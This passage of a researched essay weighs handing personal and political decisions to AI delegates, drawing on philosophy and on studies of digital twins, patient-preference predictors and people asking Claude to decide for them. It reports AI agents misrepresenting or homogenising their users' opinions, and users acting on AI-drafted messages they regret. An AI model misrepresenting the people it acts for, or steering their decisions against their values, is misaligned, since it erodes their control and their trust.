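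People disagree about how much particular choices matter. Scanlon thinks it trivial that the law makes him wear a seat belt, while others consider it a significant loss. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) found similar variety when they surveyed 289 American adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Each person considered nine tasks that an AI agent might do, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over tasks involving travel and communication than those involving mental health, physical health or professional work. Those who worried that automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less of that task automated. In their own words, many said they would let AI do much of the work but wanted to stay involved or have the final say.

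The survey shows that many people value being involved in a choice as well as getting a good result, so a policy that counted only results would leave out something they care about. It can't show that they are right to value their involvement, and some might change their minds after a month with a good agent.

### A right to a human decision

Tasioulas (2023), a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues more broadly in his lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that many technologists treat ethics as an optimisation problem. They take well-being to be pleasure or satisfied preferences, and think our duty is to produce as much of it as possible. He replies that understanding, relationships and achievement also make a life go well. He adds that, on this view of duty, the Romans could be obliged to keep feeding a few Christians to lions if enough people enjoyed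 watching.

He also thinks people have an interest in using their *rational autonomy*, which is the ability to step back from their inclinations and from what society approves, examine both, and act on what they conclude. People can feel pleasure or have their preferences satisfied without using this ability. An algorithm could therefore give Ines everything she prefers and still leave this interest unmet.

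Tasioulas then asks whether people have a human right to have humans rather than machines make certain decisions about them, and his main example is a court. European data protection law already gives people a limited right to avoid fully automated decisions. The right he considers could require authorities to let people opt out of an automated decision, to let them appeal to a human, or never to automate that decision.

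He gives three grounds for such a right. One is that people need to understand a decision in order to check or challenge it. A system called Lex Machina predicted the results of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers did, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Such predictions may be useful to someone thinking of suing, but the name of a law firm is no reason for its client to lose. Language models can now write out legal reasons, which partly answers the objection, although those reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

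Another ground is that a human judge can take responsibility for a sentence, whereas the designers of a machine are only remotely responsible for each one. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even if the judge would make more errors. (Dhami herself would rather have the algorithm.)

The last is what Tasioulas calls solidarity. A judge and a defendant are both human, and a judge who shows mercy may be thinking that she could have ended up on trial herself. A machine could pass the same lenient sentence, but not in that spirit.

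These are good reasons to care how a court reaches its decisions, but we also have to weigh the quality of the decisions. One American judge admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another admitted 88%. An applicant who gets the first judge benefits little from their common humanity. Tasioulas accepts that the value of a human process can shrink or even disappear if its results are bad enough. For asylum cases, a right of appeal to a person seems better than a ban on machines, because applicants could get a more consistent first decision and still put their case to someone who must answer for the result. A ban would also prevent applicants from choosing the machine if they preferred it.

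Tasioulas doesn't think the right covers trivial matters like traffic lights. It matters most when a decision has serious effects and reasonable people could disagree about it. He suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, with each society largely free to choose which ones.

The right he describes protects people from what others do to them, so it doesn't protect Ines from her own decision to hand something over. Tasioulas says that a man who lets ChatGPT run his love life may be unromantic or even perverse, but isn't necessarily violating anyone's human rights.

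### Six things democracy provides

Votes need separate treatment because they help decide what happens to other people. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) list six values that democracy serves and ask whether language models would serve them too. One use they consider is a model that predicts a citizen's choices and stands in for her. They give the last four verdicts in the table, and the first two follow from their definitions.

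| Value | What democracy should provide | If a model predicts each vote |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | An equal say for every citizen | Kept on paper, with one vote per delegate |
| Authorisation | Control over those who act for the citizens | Depends on whether citizens can check their delegates |
| Participation | A chance to develop civic virtue by taking part | Lost |
| Conciliation | A clear reason for losers to accept defeat | Weakened |
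| Transformation | A chance to change one's mind by meeting opponents | Mostly lost |
| Collective intelligence | Better decisions from many different minds | Doubtful |

Lazar and Manuali set aside whether the predictions would be accurate. They grant that politicians often represent voters badly and that a good delegate might be more faithful, so they think the experiment is worth running. But even a perfect delegate would not make Ines a better citizen, because she would not be doing anything.

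Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* gives historical background for this objection. It contrasts politics that collects people's preferences with politics that forms citizens. In ancient Athens, the assembly met about forty times a year, and most male citizens spent a year on the council that set its agenda, although professional administrators would have been quicker. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, similarly valued juries for what they taught jurors, even though he thought judges made fewer errors of law.

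The Athenian assembly also voted to slaughter the people of Mytilene, so practice didn't always make its members wise. Most modern citizens get far less practice than the Athenians did. If Ines votes every four years after ten minutes' thought, she would lose little civic education by handing her vote to a delegate, though someone who serves on juries and argues at council meetings would lose more. Donahue's worry that a people would lose its chance of moral achievement also applies more strongly where citizens have done the work of deciding.

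Delegates would also make it harder for people to change one another's minds. A model that relies on an old survey treats Ines's opinions as fixed, but its designers could solve that by having it ask her again. Lazar and Manuali see a deeper loss, which is that she would no longer have to face people who disagree with her. In the earlier example, a father's story at a public meeting persuaded her to vote for school ramps instead of a railway station. A perfect delegate could have predicted the story's effect and voted for the ramps while she stayed at home. The ramps would still get built, but she and the father would not have come to understand each other.

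Losers might also find it harder to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali make this point most forcefully about systems in which a language model writes a statement meant to express everyone's view. No fixed rule leads from what people said to what the model wrote, so a person who dislikes the statement can't check it. The objection is weaker for a simple count of delegates' votes, which would be easier to follow, but the losers would still have to believe that their neighbours would have voted as their delegates did.

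The doubt about collective intelligence comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of finding it. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all copy one adviser who is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time. Delegates built on similar models might make many of the same mistakes, even if their owners would make different ones.

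Some evidence of this comes from a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) compared opinions that agents wrote from stored notes about a user with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. On a measure where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, the average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.75 when agents worked from notes and 0.65 after interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users who sit through an interview may already have more unusual views. Still, the agents seem to have added a good deal of their own to the opinions they wrote for users.

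Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should not be used in formal decisions, because people with conflicting interests need a procedure that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote with protection for basic rights meets these conditions, but a language model doesn't, since nobody can fully inspect how it reached its answer and people with a lot at stake would have good reason to try to manipulate it.

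They are more hopeful about public debate, where models could translate official documents, explain them in simpler words, moderate discussions or help people find better sources than their social media feeds offer. Ines can ignore a bad summary or look for another one, which she can't do with a law. The contrast is useful, but it may make public debate look safer than it is. Without anyone being able to demand a recount, a model that chose the news for ten million people could influence an election more than a few faulty delegates could.

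### Authorising what one understands

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI called Landru that studies the whole population and proposes better policies than politicians do. The politicians start to copy its proposals, and eventually the citizens vote to let it make all the decisions. Slater argues that something would be missing even if every citizen liked the results.

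Slater compares Landru to an office assistant. If the assistant orders new furniture without asking, his employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have ordered the same furniture a week later, because he predicted her agreement without getting it. If she has told him to decide such things, he does her no wrong, but she still hasn't made the decision herself. Slater thinks this matters because autonomous people are responsible for the shape of their own lives, and he thinks the same is true of a people. Citizens must therefore *authorise* important decisions, which they can't do if they know nothing about the decisions or the reasons for them. They could not properly approve the policies of an AI that was unable to explain them.

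This doesn't require people to understand everything about whoever advises them. Ines can authorise surgery she couldn't perform if she knows what it will involve, what could go wrong and why her doctor recommends it. She doesn't need to know how the scanner works. Slater doesn't require every citizen to follow the AI's explanation either, as long as some can follow it and explain it to the rest. Voters already support tax laws they haven't read. In some matters, the public may only need to set a general direction.

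So citizens could let an AI draft a law and then vote on it, provided they were told the reasons for it. Slater also considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He doesn't say how often people must vote, but thinks they need a regular say. Fifty years is surely too long, since someone born the day after one vote would be nearly fifty before they could vote.

### When people want to hand decisions over

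A defender of the algorithm can reply that Ines may freely choose to hand decisions over, and that it would be paternalistic to stop her. Mill discusses the extreme case, in which a person sells himself into slavery. He thinks the law is right not to enforce the contract, and writes that freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". We normally respect people's choices partly because a choice is evidence that the person finds the result at least bearable. A slave can't leave, so his staying is not evidence that he finds slavery bearable.

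The strength of the reply depends on how much Ines hands over. If the algorithm only advises her, she still makes every decision. Mill says people must be free to give and take advice about anything they are free to do, though he has doubts about advisers who profit from what they recommend. If the algorithm acts unless she objects, the reply is still strong, because each week that she knowingly leaves it running is new evidence that she wants it.

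If the algorithm's decisions can't be appealed, the reply works only within limits. Mill accepts that people often have to bind themselves, but thinks they should have some freedom to withdraw from almost any agreement that isn't about money. Ines might reasonably have her phone block calls to her former boyfriend until morning, or lock away part of her savings for a year. She would be unwise to let the algorithm choose all her jobs for life, and Mill's argument suggests that nobody should hold her to that agreement.

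Her consent also covers only her own affairs. Mill distinguishes a person's freedom in his own concerns from his power over others, which he thinks the state should watch closely. When a majority votes to let Landru rule, it gives Landru power over people who voted against it and children who could not vote. The majority's free choice doesn't justify putting the others under a ruler they can't remove.

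Another reply is that people already delegate to doctors and representatives, and nobody thinks they give up their autonomy by doing so. This shows that people needn't make every decision themselves. But most of what doctors do is closer to advice, because a competent patient can refuse. A surgeon who finds something unexpected during an operation may have to act without asking, but only for a few hours and usually within what the patient agreed to beforehand.

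Representatives have more freedom, because a citizen can't veto her representative's vote on a bill. Between elections he decides for her, and she has few ways to appeal, though she can write to him, argue with him in public and help to remove him. If people accept this from a politician, they could accept it from software that they could question and dismiss just as easily. Tasioulas would add that the politician can take responsibility for his vote and the software can't. That seems important for laws and prison sentences, but less so for choosing a pension fund. So the comparison supports software delegates that advise or that act unless someone objects, and perhaps some that decide for a limited time. It doesn't support a system that nobody can dismiss, because people don't give doctors or representatives that much power.

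The most promising reply is that a delegate leaves Ines in charge as long as she can correct or recall it. Low and colleagues built a website meant to make this possible. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and joins debates at intervals the user sets. The user can edit the notes, rewrite or withdraw anything the agent has said, and change how it ranked other people's proposals. The site then recalculates the group's conclusion.

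In practice, users have to notice that something needs correcting. When Low and colleagues wrote, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions, about fifteen each, and users did not have to know about most of the debates their agents had joined. Each week, the site emails users about the one action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. This is sensible and takes little of their attention, but the model compares the agent's words with the agent's own notes, so it will miss errors in the notes and anything the user has changed her mind about since.

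The power to recall a delegate matters most when the algorithm acts unless Ines objects, provided she finds out in time and can undo what it has done. She can withdraw an opinion it posted on a website, but she may not be able to get back a job it resigned from on her behalf. The power adds little when the algorithm only advises, since she can ignore the advice, and by definition she doesn't have it when the algorithm decides with no appeal. She must also still be able to tell when her delegate is wrong, which may become harder if she has let it decide for years.

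## How well algorithms predict what people want

Harari's second premise, that an algorithm will know people's wishes better than they do, depends on how good the predictions are, while Mill's and Scanlon's arguments apply even to a perfect predictor. Researchers have tested parts of Harari's premise by having algorithms predict people's votes, survey answers and medical choices, then checking the predictions against what those people said.

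### Brazilian voters and their types

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, visitors to a website called Brazucracia saw two policies at a time from the programmes of the main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. They might have to choose, for example, between curbing tax evasion and privatising more state companies. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 people among 67 policies, to test whether language models could act as delegates in Hidalgo's augmented democracy. (Hidalgo was a co-author of the study when it first came out in 2024.)

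The researchers randomly split the participants into two halves. They trained each model on the first half, giving it each person's choices and a short description of the person, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree living in Rio de Janeiro. Then they gave it descriptions of people in the second half and had it predict their choices. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The next best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was right 70.4% of the time.

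In this test, the models predicted each person's choices from traits such as age and education, without data on any other choices that person had made. Two women of the same age, education, politics and city would get identical predictions, even if one had a son in prison and cared a great deal about sentencing. Hidalgo's digital twin is supposed to learn from its owner's answers, so the 76.7% figure doesn't measure how accurate the twin would be.

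The models learned more than party loyalty. One simple rule is to predict that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's policies and a policy that wasn't in his programme, this rule was right 71% of the time, and every language model was right at least 80% of the time. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule couldn't make a prediction, but the models were still right between 65% and 77% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from learning which policies nearly everyone likes. A model that had learned that clean energy was popular could predict many choices correctly without any information about the person.

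All six language models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and for people without a degree than for graduates. The sample contained more liberals than conservatives, but the gap between them remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers of each. This matters for elections because errors that mostly affect one side don't cancel out. In some cases, swapping the order of the two policies also changed a model's choice more than 30% of the time.

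The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for about fifty more people raised this to about 75%. A government might find this useful as a cheap opinion poll, but a citizen's own delegate could still vote against what that citizen wanted.

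### Ten votes in a row

Suppose Ines's delegate is right 76.7% of the time and has to fill in a ballot with ten questions. If each prediction is equally likely to be right, and a mistake on one question doesn't make a mistake on another more likely, the chance that the whole ballot is right is

0.767¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

So the delegate would match Ines's choices on about 7.7 of the ten votes on average, but it would match all ten only about 7% of the time. To match all ten 90% of the time, it would need to be about 99% accurate on each question.

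The 7% figure is also based on everyone being equally easy to predict. Suppose delegates are right 95% of the time for half the voters and 58% of the time for the other half. Average accuracy is almost the same, but about 30% of ballots are now entirely right, and nearly all of them belong to voters in the first half. Ines would have to check her delegate's predictions to find out which half she was in.

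Requiring every vote to be right may be too strict, since many people wouldn't mind a wrong vote on a question they barely care about. But average accuracy doesn't show whether the mistakes fall on those questions or on the one that made Ines want to vote.

### Newer models and longer interviews

The models in the Brazilian experiment are now several generations old. Newer ones are good at predicting how groups differ. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted the direction of the differences between groups 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a specialised system that can run on a laptop and 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. But even if older people are more likely to support a policy, a delegate can't be sure that its own 70-year-old owner does.

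*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions about individuals. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives, families and views. The participants also filled in surveys, took part in experiments and played games for money. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different amounts of this information about each person and predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social and political attitudes. The researchers removed the questions being predicted, and close equivalents, from the model's input.

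| Basis of the prediction | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

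Given only people's demographics, one of the strongest models of 2026 did barely better than a rule that gave everyone the most common answer. So a better model doesn't make up for knowing only a person's demographics. The figures are lower than those from Brazil partly because many of the questions had more than two possible answers.

The interviews and surveys made the predictions noticeably more accurate. They also narrowed the gap in accuracy between political groups from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2, which is as large as the gap in how consistently those groups answered the questions themselves. But more data brought smaller and smaller gains, which matters for Harari's expectation that algorithms will know people because they will have so much data about them. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, about an hour and a half of conversation, accuracy fell only from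 69.4% to 67.1%.

Even when based on an interview and survey answers, the simulated people were too predictable politically. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their general ideology was 0.26 among the real participants and 0.38 among the simulated ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A delegate of this kind would represent Ines as more consistently conservative or liberal than she is.

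The extra information didn't help with the games, in which players made decisions such as how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys missed by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated players leaned too far towards whatever earned them the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value without showing how they act when something is at stake. That is a serious limitation for a delegate meant to bargain or spend on someone's behalf.

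### People's own consistency

The last row of the table matters because people don't always give the same answer twice. If Ines answers a question differently two weeks later, it would be unfair to expect an algorithm to predict both answers. Researchers therefore often divide an algorithm's accuracy by people's consistency. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' study became known for a figure of 85%, which was this kind of ratio rather than the proportion of answers the model got right.

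The best result with Claude Opus 5.5 comes to 72.8/79.5, or 92% of people's own consistency. That sounds close to perfect, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75%, without knowing anything about anyone. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the most common answer and people's own consistency the algorithm covered:

(72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

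By this measure it went about two thirds of the way.

An algorithm could still predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. Suppose Ines supports a new railway and says so nine times out of ten, but one time in ten she is distracted or in a bad mood and says the opposite. Two of her answers will match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while an algorithm that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time. If a digital twin regularly did better than people's own retests, that would be the first good evidence that its predictions reflected their settled opinions better than any single answer of theirs does. The twins in Park and colleagues' study didn't do better than the retests.

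### Predicting the average or the person

A larger public dataset gives a similar figure. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks, on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. They held back 88 questions to test the digital twins and later asked participants those questions again. People's two sets of answers matched with a score of 81.7%. The twins scored 71.7%, about 88% of that.

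The scoring gives partial credit for near misses. If someone answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin predicts 4, the prediction is off by two out of a possible six points and scores 67%. Twins can therefore score quite well by predicting answers near the middle, even if they fail to identify which people answer near the ends.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested for knowledge that this kind of score can miss. They used twelve experiments from the same dataset, in which each participant saw one of two versions of a question. They calculated how far each person's answer was above or below the average for that version, did the same for the twins, and correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins tracked people's differences perfectly, and 0 would mean that they gave no useful indication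 of them. The median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the twelve were below 0.10.

One experiment tested *framing*, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. On average, the wording changed the twins' answers about as much as it changed the people's. But the correlation between individuals and their own twins was 0.003, so the twins would have predicted individual answers about as well if they had been matched to people at random.

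This was a hard test for the twins. They ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small and old model, and a person's survey answers may not show how strongly framing affects them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of what Democrats and Republicans believe about each other, where a person's party is clearly relevant, and tried six models, including GPT-5.4. Newer models and fuller descriptions improved some results but didn't reliably reduce how many real people researchers would need to ask.

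A simulation of a person can pick up what is particular about her when the question is close to things she has talked about. Park and colleagues compared each simulation's prediction with the generic answer the model produced when given no information about the person. Predictions based on demographics matched the generic answer 75% of the time and the person's own answer 61% of the time. Predictions based on an interview and survey answers matched the person's own answer 73% of the time and the generic answer 64% of the time. The interview contained the answer in about one case in ten, and gave the model a basis for working it out in about four in ten.

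The results can be worse when the questions are further from anything the person has discussed. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they did their jobs, built an agent for each, and had the workers and agents rate ideas for new AI products. The agents' ratings resembled those of the group as a whole but did not match those of the particular workers they were based on. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) points out that a model may have read about famous experiments in training, so new ideas are also a fairer test.

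Researchers built most of these twins from interviews and surveys designed for the purpose. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes a lack of published work on twins built from the mixed records that companies already hold, such as loyalty programmes and old customer surveys. Harari imagines an algorithm with access to more intimate data, including people's emails and heartbeats. Such data might contain much that people would never tell an interviewer, but studies of twins built from interviews and surveys can't show how much it would improve predictions.

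### Delegates and their owners' corrections

An algorithm that acts for someone can leave the choices it is less sure about to that person. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), digital twins filled in surveys for paid survey-takers, but answered a question only when the model gave its prediction a probability above 75%. The twins answered 51.1% of the questions and left the rest to the workers. Their answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

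This is a simple version of the delegate that Schneier and Sanders want, which consults its owner when its predictions are uncertain. It would save Ines about half the work. A one-point error matters more near the middle of the scale, where moving from 4 to 5 turns indifference into support and could put her on the wrong side of a yes-or-no vote. Moving from 6 to 7 only makes her agreement stronger.

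On Habermolt, a website where agents debate for their users, agents wrote more uniform opinions when they worked only from their notes about users than after an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues also found that agents with longer notes tended to write opinions slightly more similar to the others in the same debate, with a correlation of 0.15. They caution that people with long notes may be an unusual group who think alike.

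Uniform opinions may still be accurate, since users may really agree with one another. The users were in the best position to judge, but of the 91 whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions, or may never have read them. Low and colleagues treat the lack of corrections as a problem, and they are probably right, because a user who hasn't read an opinion can't have approved it.

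Corrections also had a limited effect. When a user corrected an opinion, the agent usually updated its notes and could do better in future debates, but it didn't fix the same mistake in earlier ones. The site also had no way to distinguish an agent's misrepresentation from a user's change of mind. The more debates an agent joins, the more time it saves its user if it is accurate, but the more mistakes she has to correct if it isn't.

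### Patients who can't be asked

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors often ask a relative to predict what the patient would have wanted. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that in many of these cases no option is medically superior. If Ines were unconscious, for example, someone would have to guess how much she would mind a long recovery.

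Nobody can check a guess about a patient's wishes while the patient is unconscious, so researchers describe imaginary situations to patients who can still answer and ask what treatment they would want. They separately ask a relative to predict the patient's answers (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). One review covered 16 studies of this kind with 2,595 pairs, each made up of a patient and a relative or other representative.

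*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which surrogates predicted patients' wishes with 68% accuracy. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't significantly help. Across the studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median accuracy was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one of these, a small study from 1994, however, earlier discussions were associated with much better predictions.

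A high accuracy rate can mean little when almost everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and representatives who considered what to do after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the representatives correctly predicted the patient's choice 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting that everyone wanted it would have been right 97.5% of the time. The representatives identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

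Statisticians correct for this with a measure called *kappa*:

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e)

Here a is the proportion of pairs that agreed, and e is the proportion that would agree if the representatives' answers were shuffled among the patients. A κ of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no better than shuffling. For the stroke drug, a is 0.96 and e is about 0.951, so κ is about 0.18. Across all four scenarios the representatives were right 76.5% of the time, about as often as the best model in Brazil, but κ was never higher than 0.18.

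In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, the idea is to survey many people about their characteristics, values and treatment wishes, then use a statistical model to estimate what a similar patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports what it calls the first proof of concept using machine learning. It used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, one used information likely to be in a medical record, and one added more about the person's own preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

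That result is striking because most people would rather trust a husband or wife than a formula. It is also modest, because the models were still wrong about three people in ten on a question that could decide whether someone lives. The demographic version, like the Brazilian models, would treat a patient as a member of a group. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the resulting objection that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not the habits of people of the same age or race.

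The proposed remedy is a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and other records. NUS Medicine, which is developing one, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. As the stroke example shows, that figure is hard to judge without knowing how much the participants' preferences varied. Agreement of 86.7% would be easy to reach if nearly all of them wanted the same thing, but impressive if they were evenly divided.

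Other tests have used GPT-4 to predict choices between treatments. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave it 28 choices by each of 50 cancer patients and had it predict 20 more. It was right 70.5% of the time, but only 53% when given five earlier choices instead of 28. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026, the same team used choices between donor kidneys. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice and 80.0% when given five. A single choice reveals little about a patient, so much of that accuracy probably came from predicting which kidney most people would prefer.

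The patients in both tests were synthetic. The researchers generated them from real patients' answers, and for the kidney study they used a statistical model of how people weigh the wait for a transplant against how long the kidney works. GPT-4 therefore had to recover preferences that followed a formula, with some randomness added. A real patient may refuse a kidney for a reason that isn't in the formula, such as her brother's offer to donate one.

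Real patients also sometimes change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most people's wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, even when their health changed, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A predictor that had perfectly learned what Ines wanted at 60 could therefore be wrong about what she wants at 75, and so could her husband.

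### Accurate predictions and good choices

All these studies score a prediction by whether it matches what a person said or chose, not by whether the predicted choice was good for that person. In Brazil, a model's prediction counted as correct if it matched the policy a participant picked, whether or not that policy would have improved the participant's life. The patients judged situations they had only imagined, and people often mispredict how they would feel in such situations.

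This gap also affects the comparison between algorithms and relatives. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78% of the people deciding for patients, mostly educated white American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Some of the relatives who scored badly may therefore have been judging what was best for the patient instead of predicting what the patient would choose. In a review the article also cites, relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would.

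Suppose a man has said that he would not want resuscitation. A model predicts that he would refuse it, but his wife tells the researchers that he would want it, because she thinks he would be glad to be alive afterwards. The researchers would count the model as right and his wife as wrong, even if she were right about how he would feel.

To find out whether predicted choices are good for people, researchers would have to track what happens afterwards. For example, they could let digital twins pick evening classes for half of the volunteers, let the other half pick their own, and ask everyone at the end of the year how it had gone. They would have to decide whether to judge success by enjoyment, learning, or willingness to take the class again. No such experiment is possible for resuscitation, because doctors could not ethically assign patients to live or die, and those who died could not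 say whether the choice had been a good one.

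## What happens when people hand over their decisions

Many people already ask AI systems what to do. Researchers have begun to study whether these people go on using their own judgement, and whether a delegate serves the person it acts for or somebody else. Nobody has yet let digital twins choose people's evening classes and compared the results.

### People who ask Claude to decide

In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They had one version of Claude discard conversations that had little to do with personal judgement, such as requests for help with code. A stronger version then rated the rest on whether they could leave users with false beliefs, whether they let the model make value judgements for users, and whether they let it decide what users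 did.

The table gives the rates for the last two, from a summary that Anthropic published.

| Level | Value judgements | Rate | Actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks for the model's opinion | 1 in 70 | Asks for direction on small matters, such as when to send a message | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | Regularly has it judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 | Regularly hands over significant decisions | 1 in 113 |
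| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to it | 1 in 2,100 | Hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but these rates are averages over all conversations, about 40% of which were about software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds. Harari expects people to hand over these decisions. The figures are approximate. The ratings were within one level of a human rater's over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

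People asked Claude what to do, who was right and what to write, and they rarely argued with the answer. Claude didn't usually push them to hand over these decisions. Some had it write every message to a person they were dating and tell them when to send each one. In long conversations, some users said they couldn't think for themselves.

Someone who sends a message written by an AI has not necessarily lost anything, because it may express their feelings better than their own words would. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered only if they end up believing something false, judging by values that aren't theirs or acting against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers looked for signs such as regret. They found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. In one group of about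 fifty cases, people had sent their partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted. They often regretted it immediately, and some said "It wasn't me."

The researchers found no such signs for value judgements in the December conversations. That is only weak evidence that no harm occurred, because people who have adopted a model's values as their own have nothing to regret, and people who do regret a decision have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

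### Ratings before and after acting

Users of Claude can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when people seemed to have acted on the model's value judgements or decisions in ways that weren't true to themselves, but above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

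This is a problem for any company that judges its assistant by how much people like it. A user who gets a confident answer about her marriage may be grateful and give it a thumbs up before she finds out whether it was any good. The people who rate conversations may be unusual, and those who acted may differ from those who only asked, but the comparison still suggests that approval during a conversation is a poor guide to what people will think of their decision later.

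Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been handing over more decisions, or they may have become more willing to discuss private matters with a machine. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's judgement was getting worse. That would require following the same people over time.

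### Five days of advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as how to set boundaries or repair a friendship. One group's model had no information about them. Another group's model had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

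After the first day, both groups with a personalised model said they were less ready to take its advice than the group whose model had no information about its users. If Harari is right, they should have been more ready, because their model had more information about them. Over the five days, readiness rose in all three groups and the gap narrowed. People seem to have come to rely on the model because they were used to it, whether or not it was personalised.

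By the end, people in two of the groups were less comfortable than before about asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose model used the questionnaire were no less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model repeating facts from a form seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a friend. This explanation is a guess, and it is uncertain whether AI caused the drop, because every group used AI. Answering questions about their relationships for a week might have made people warier of asking friends anyway. If AI did cause the drop, it matters a good deal, because Ines's friends are among the few people who could tell her that her assistant has misunderstood her.

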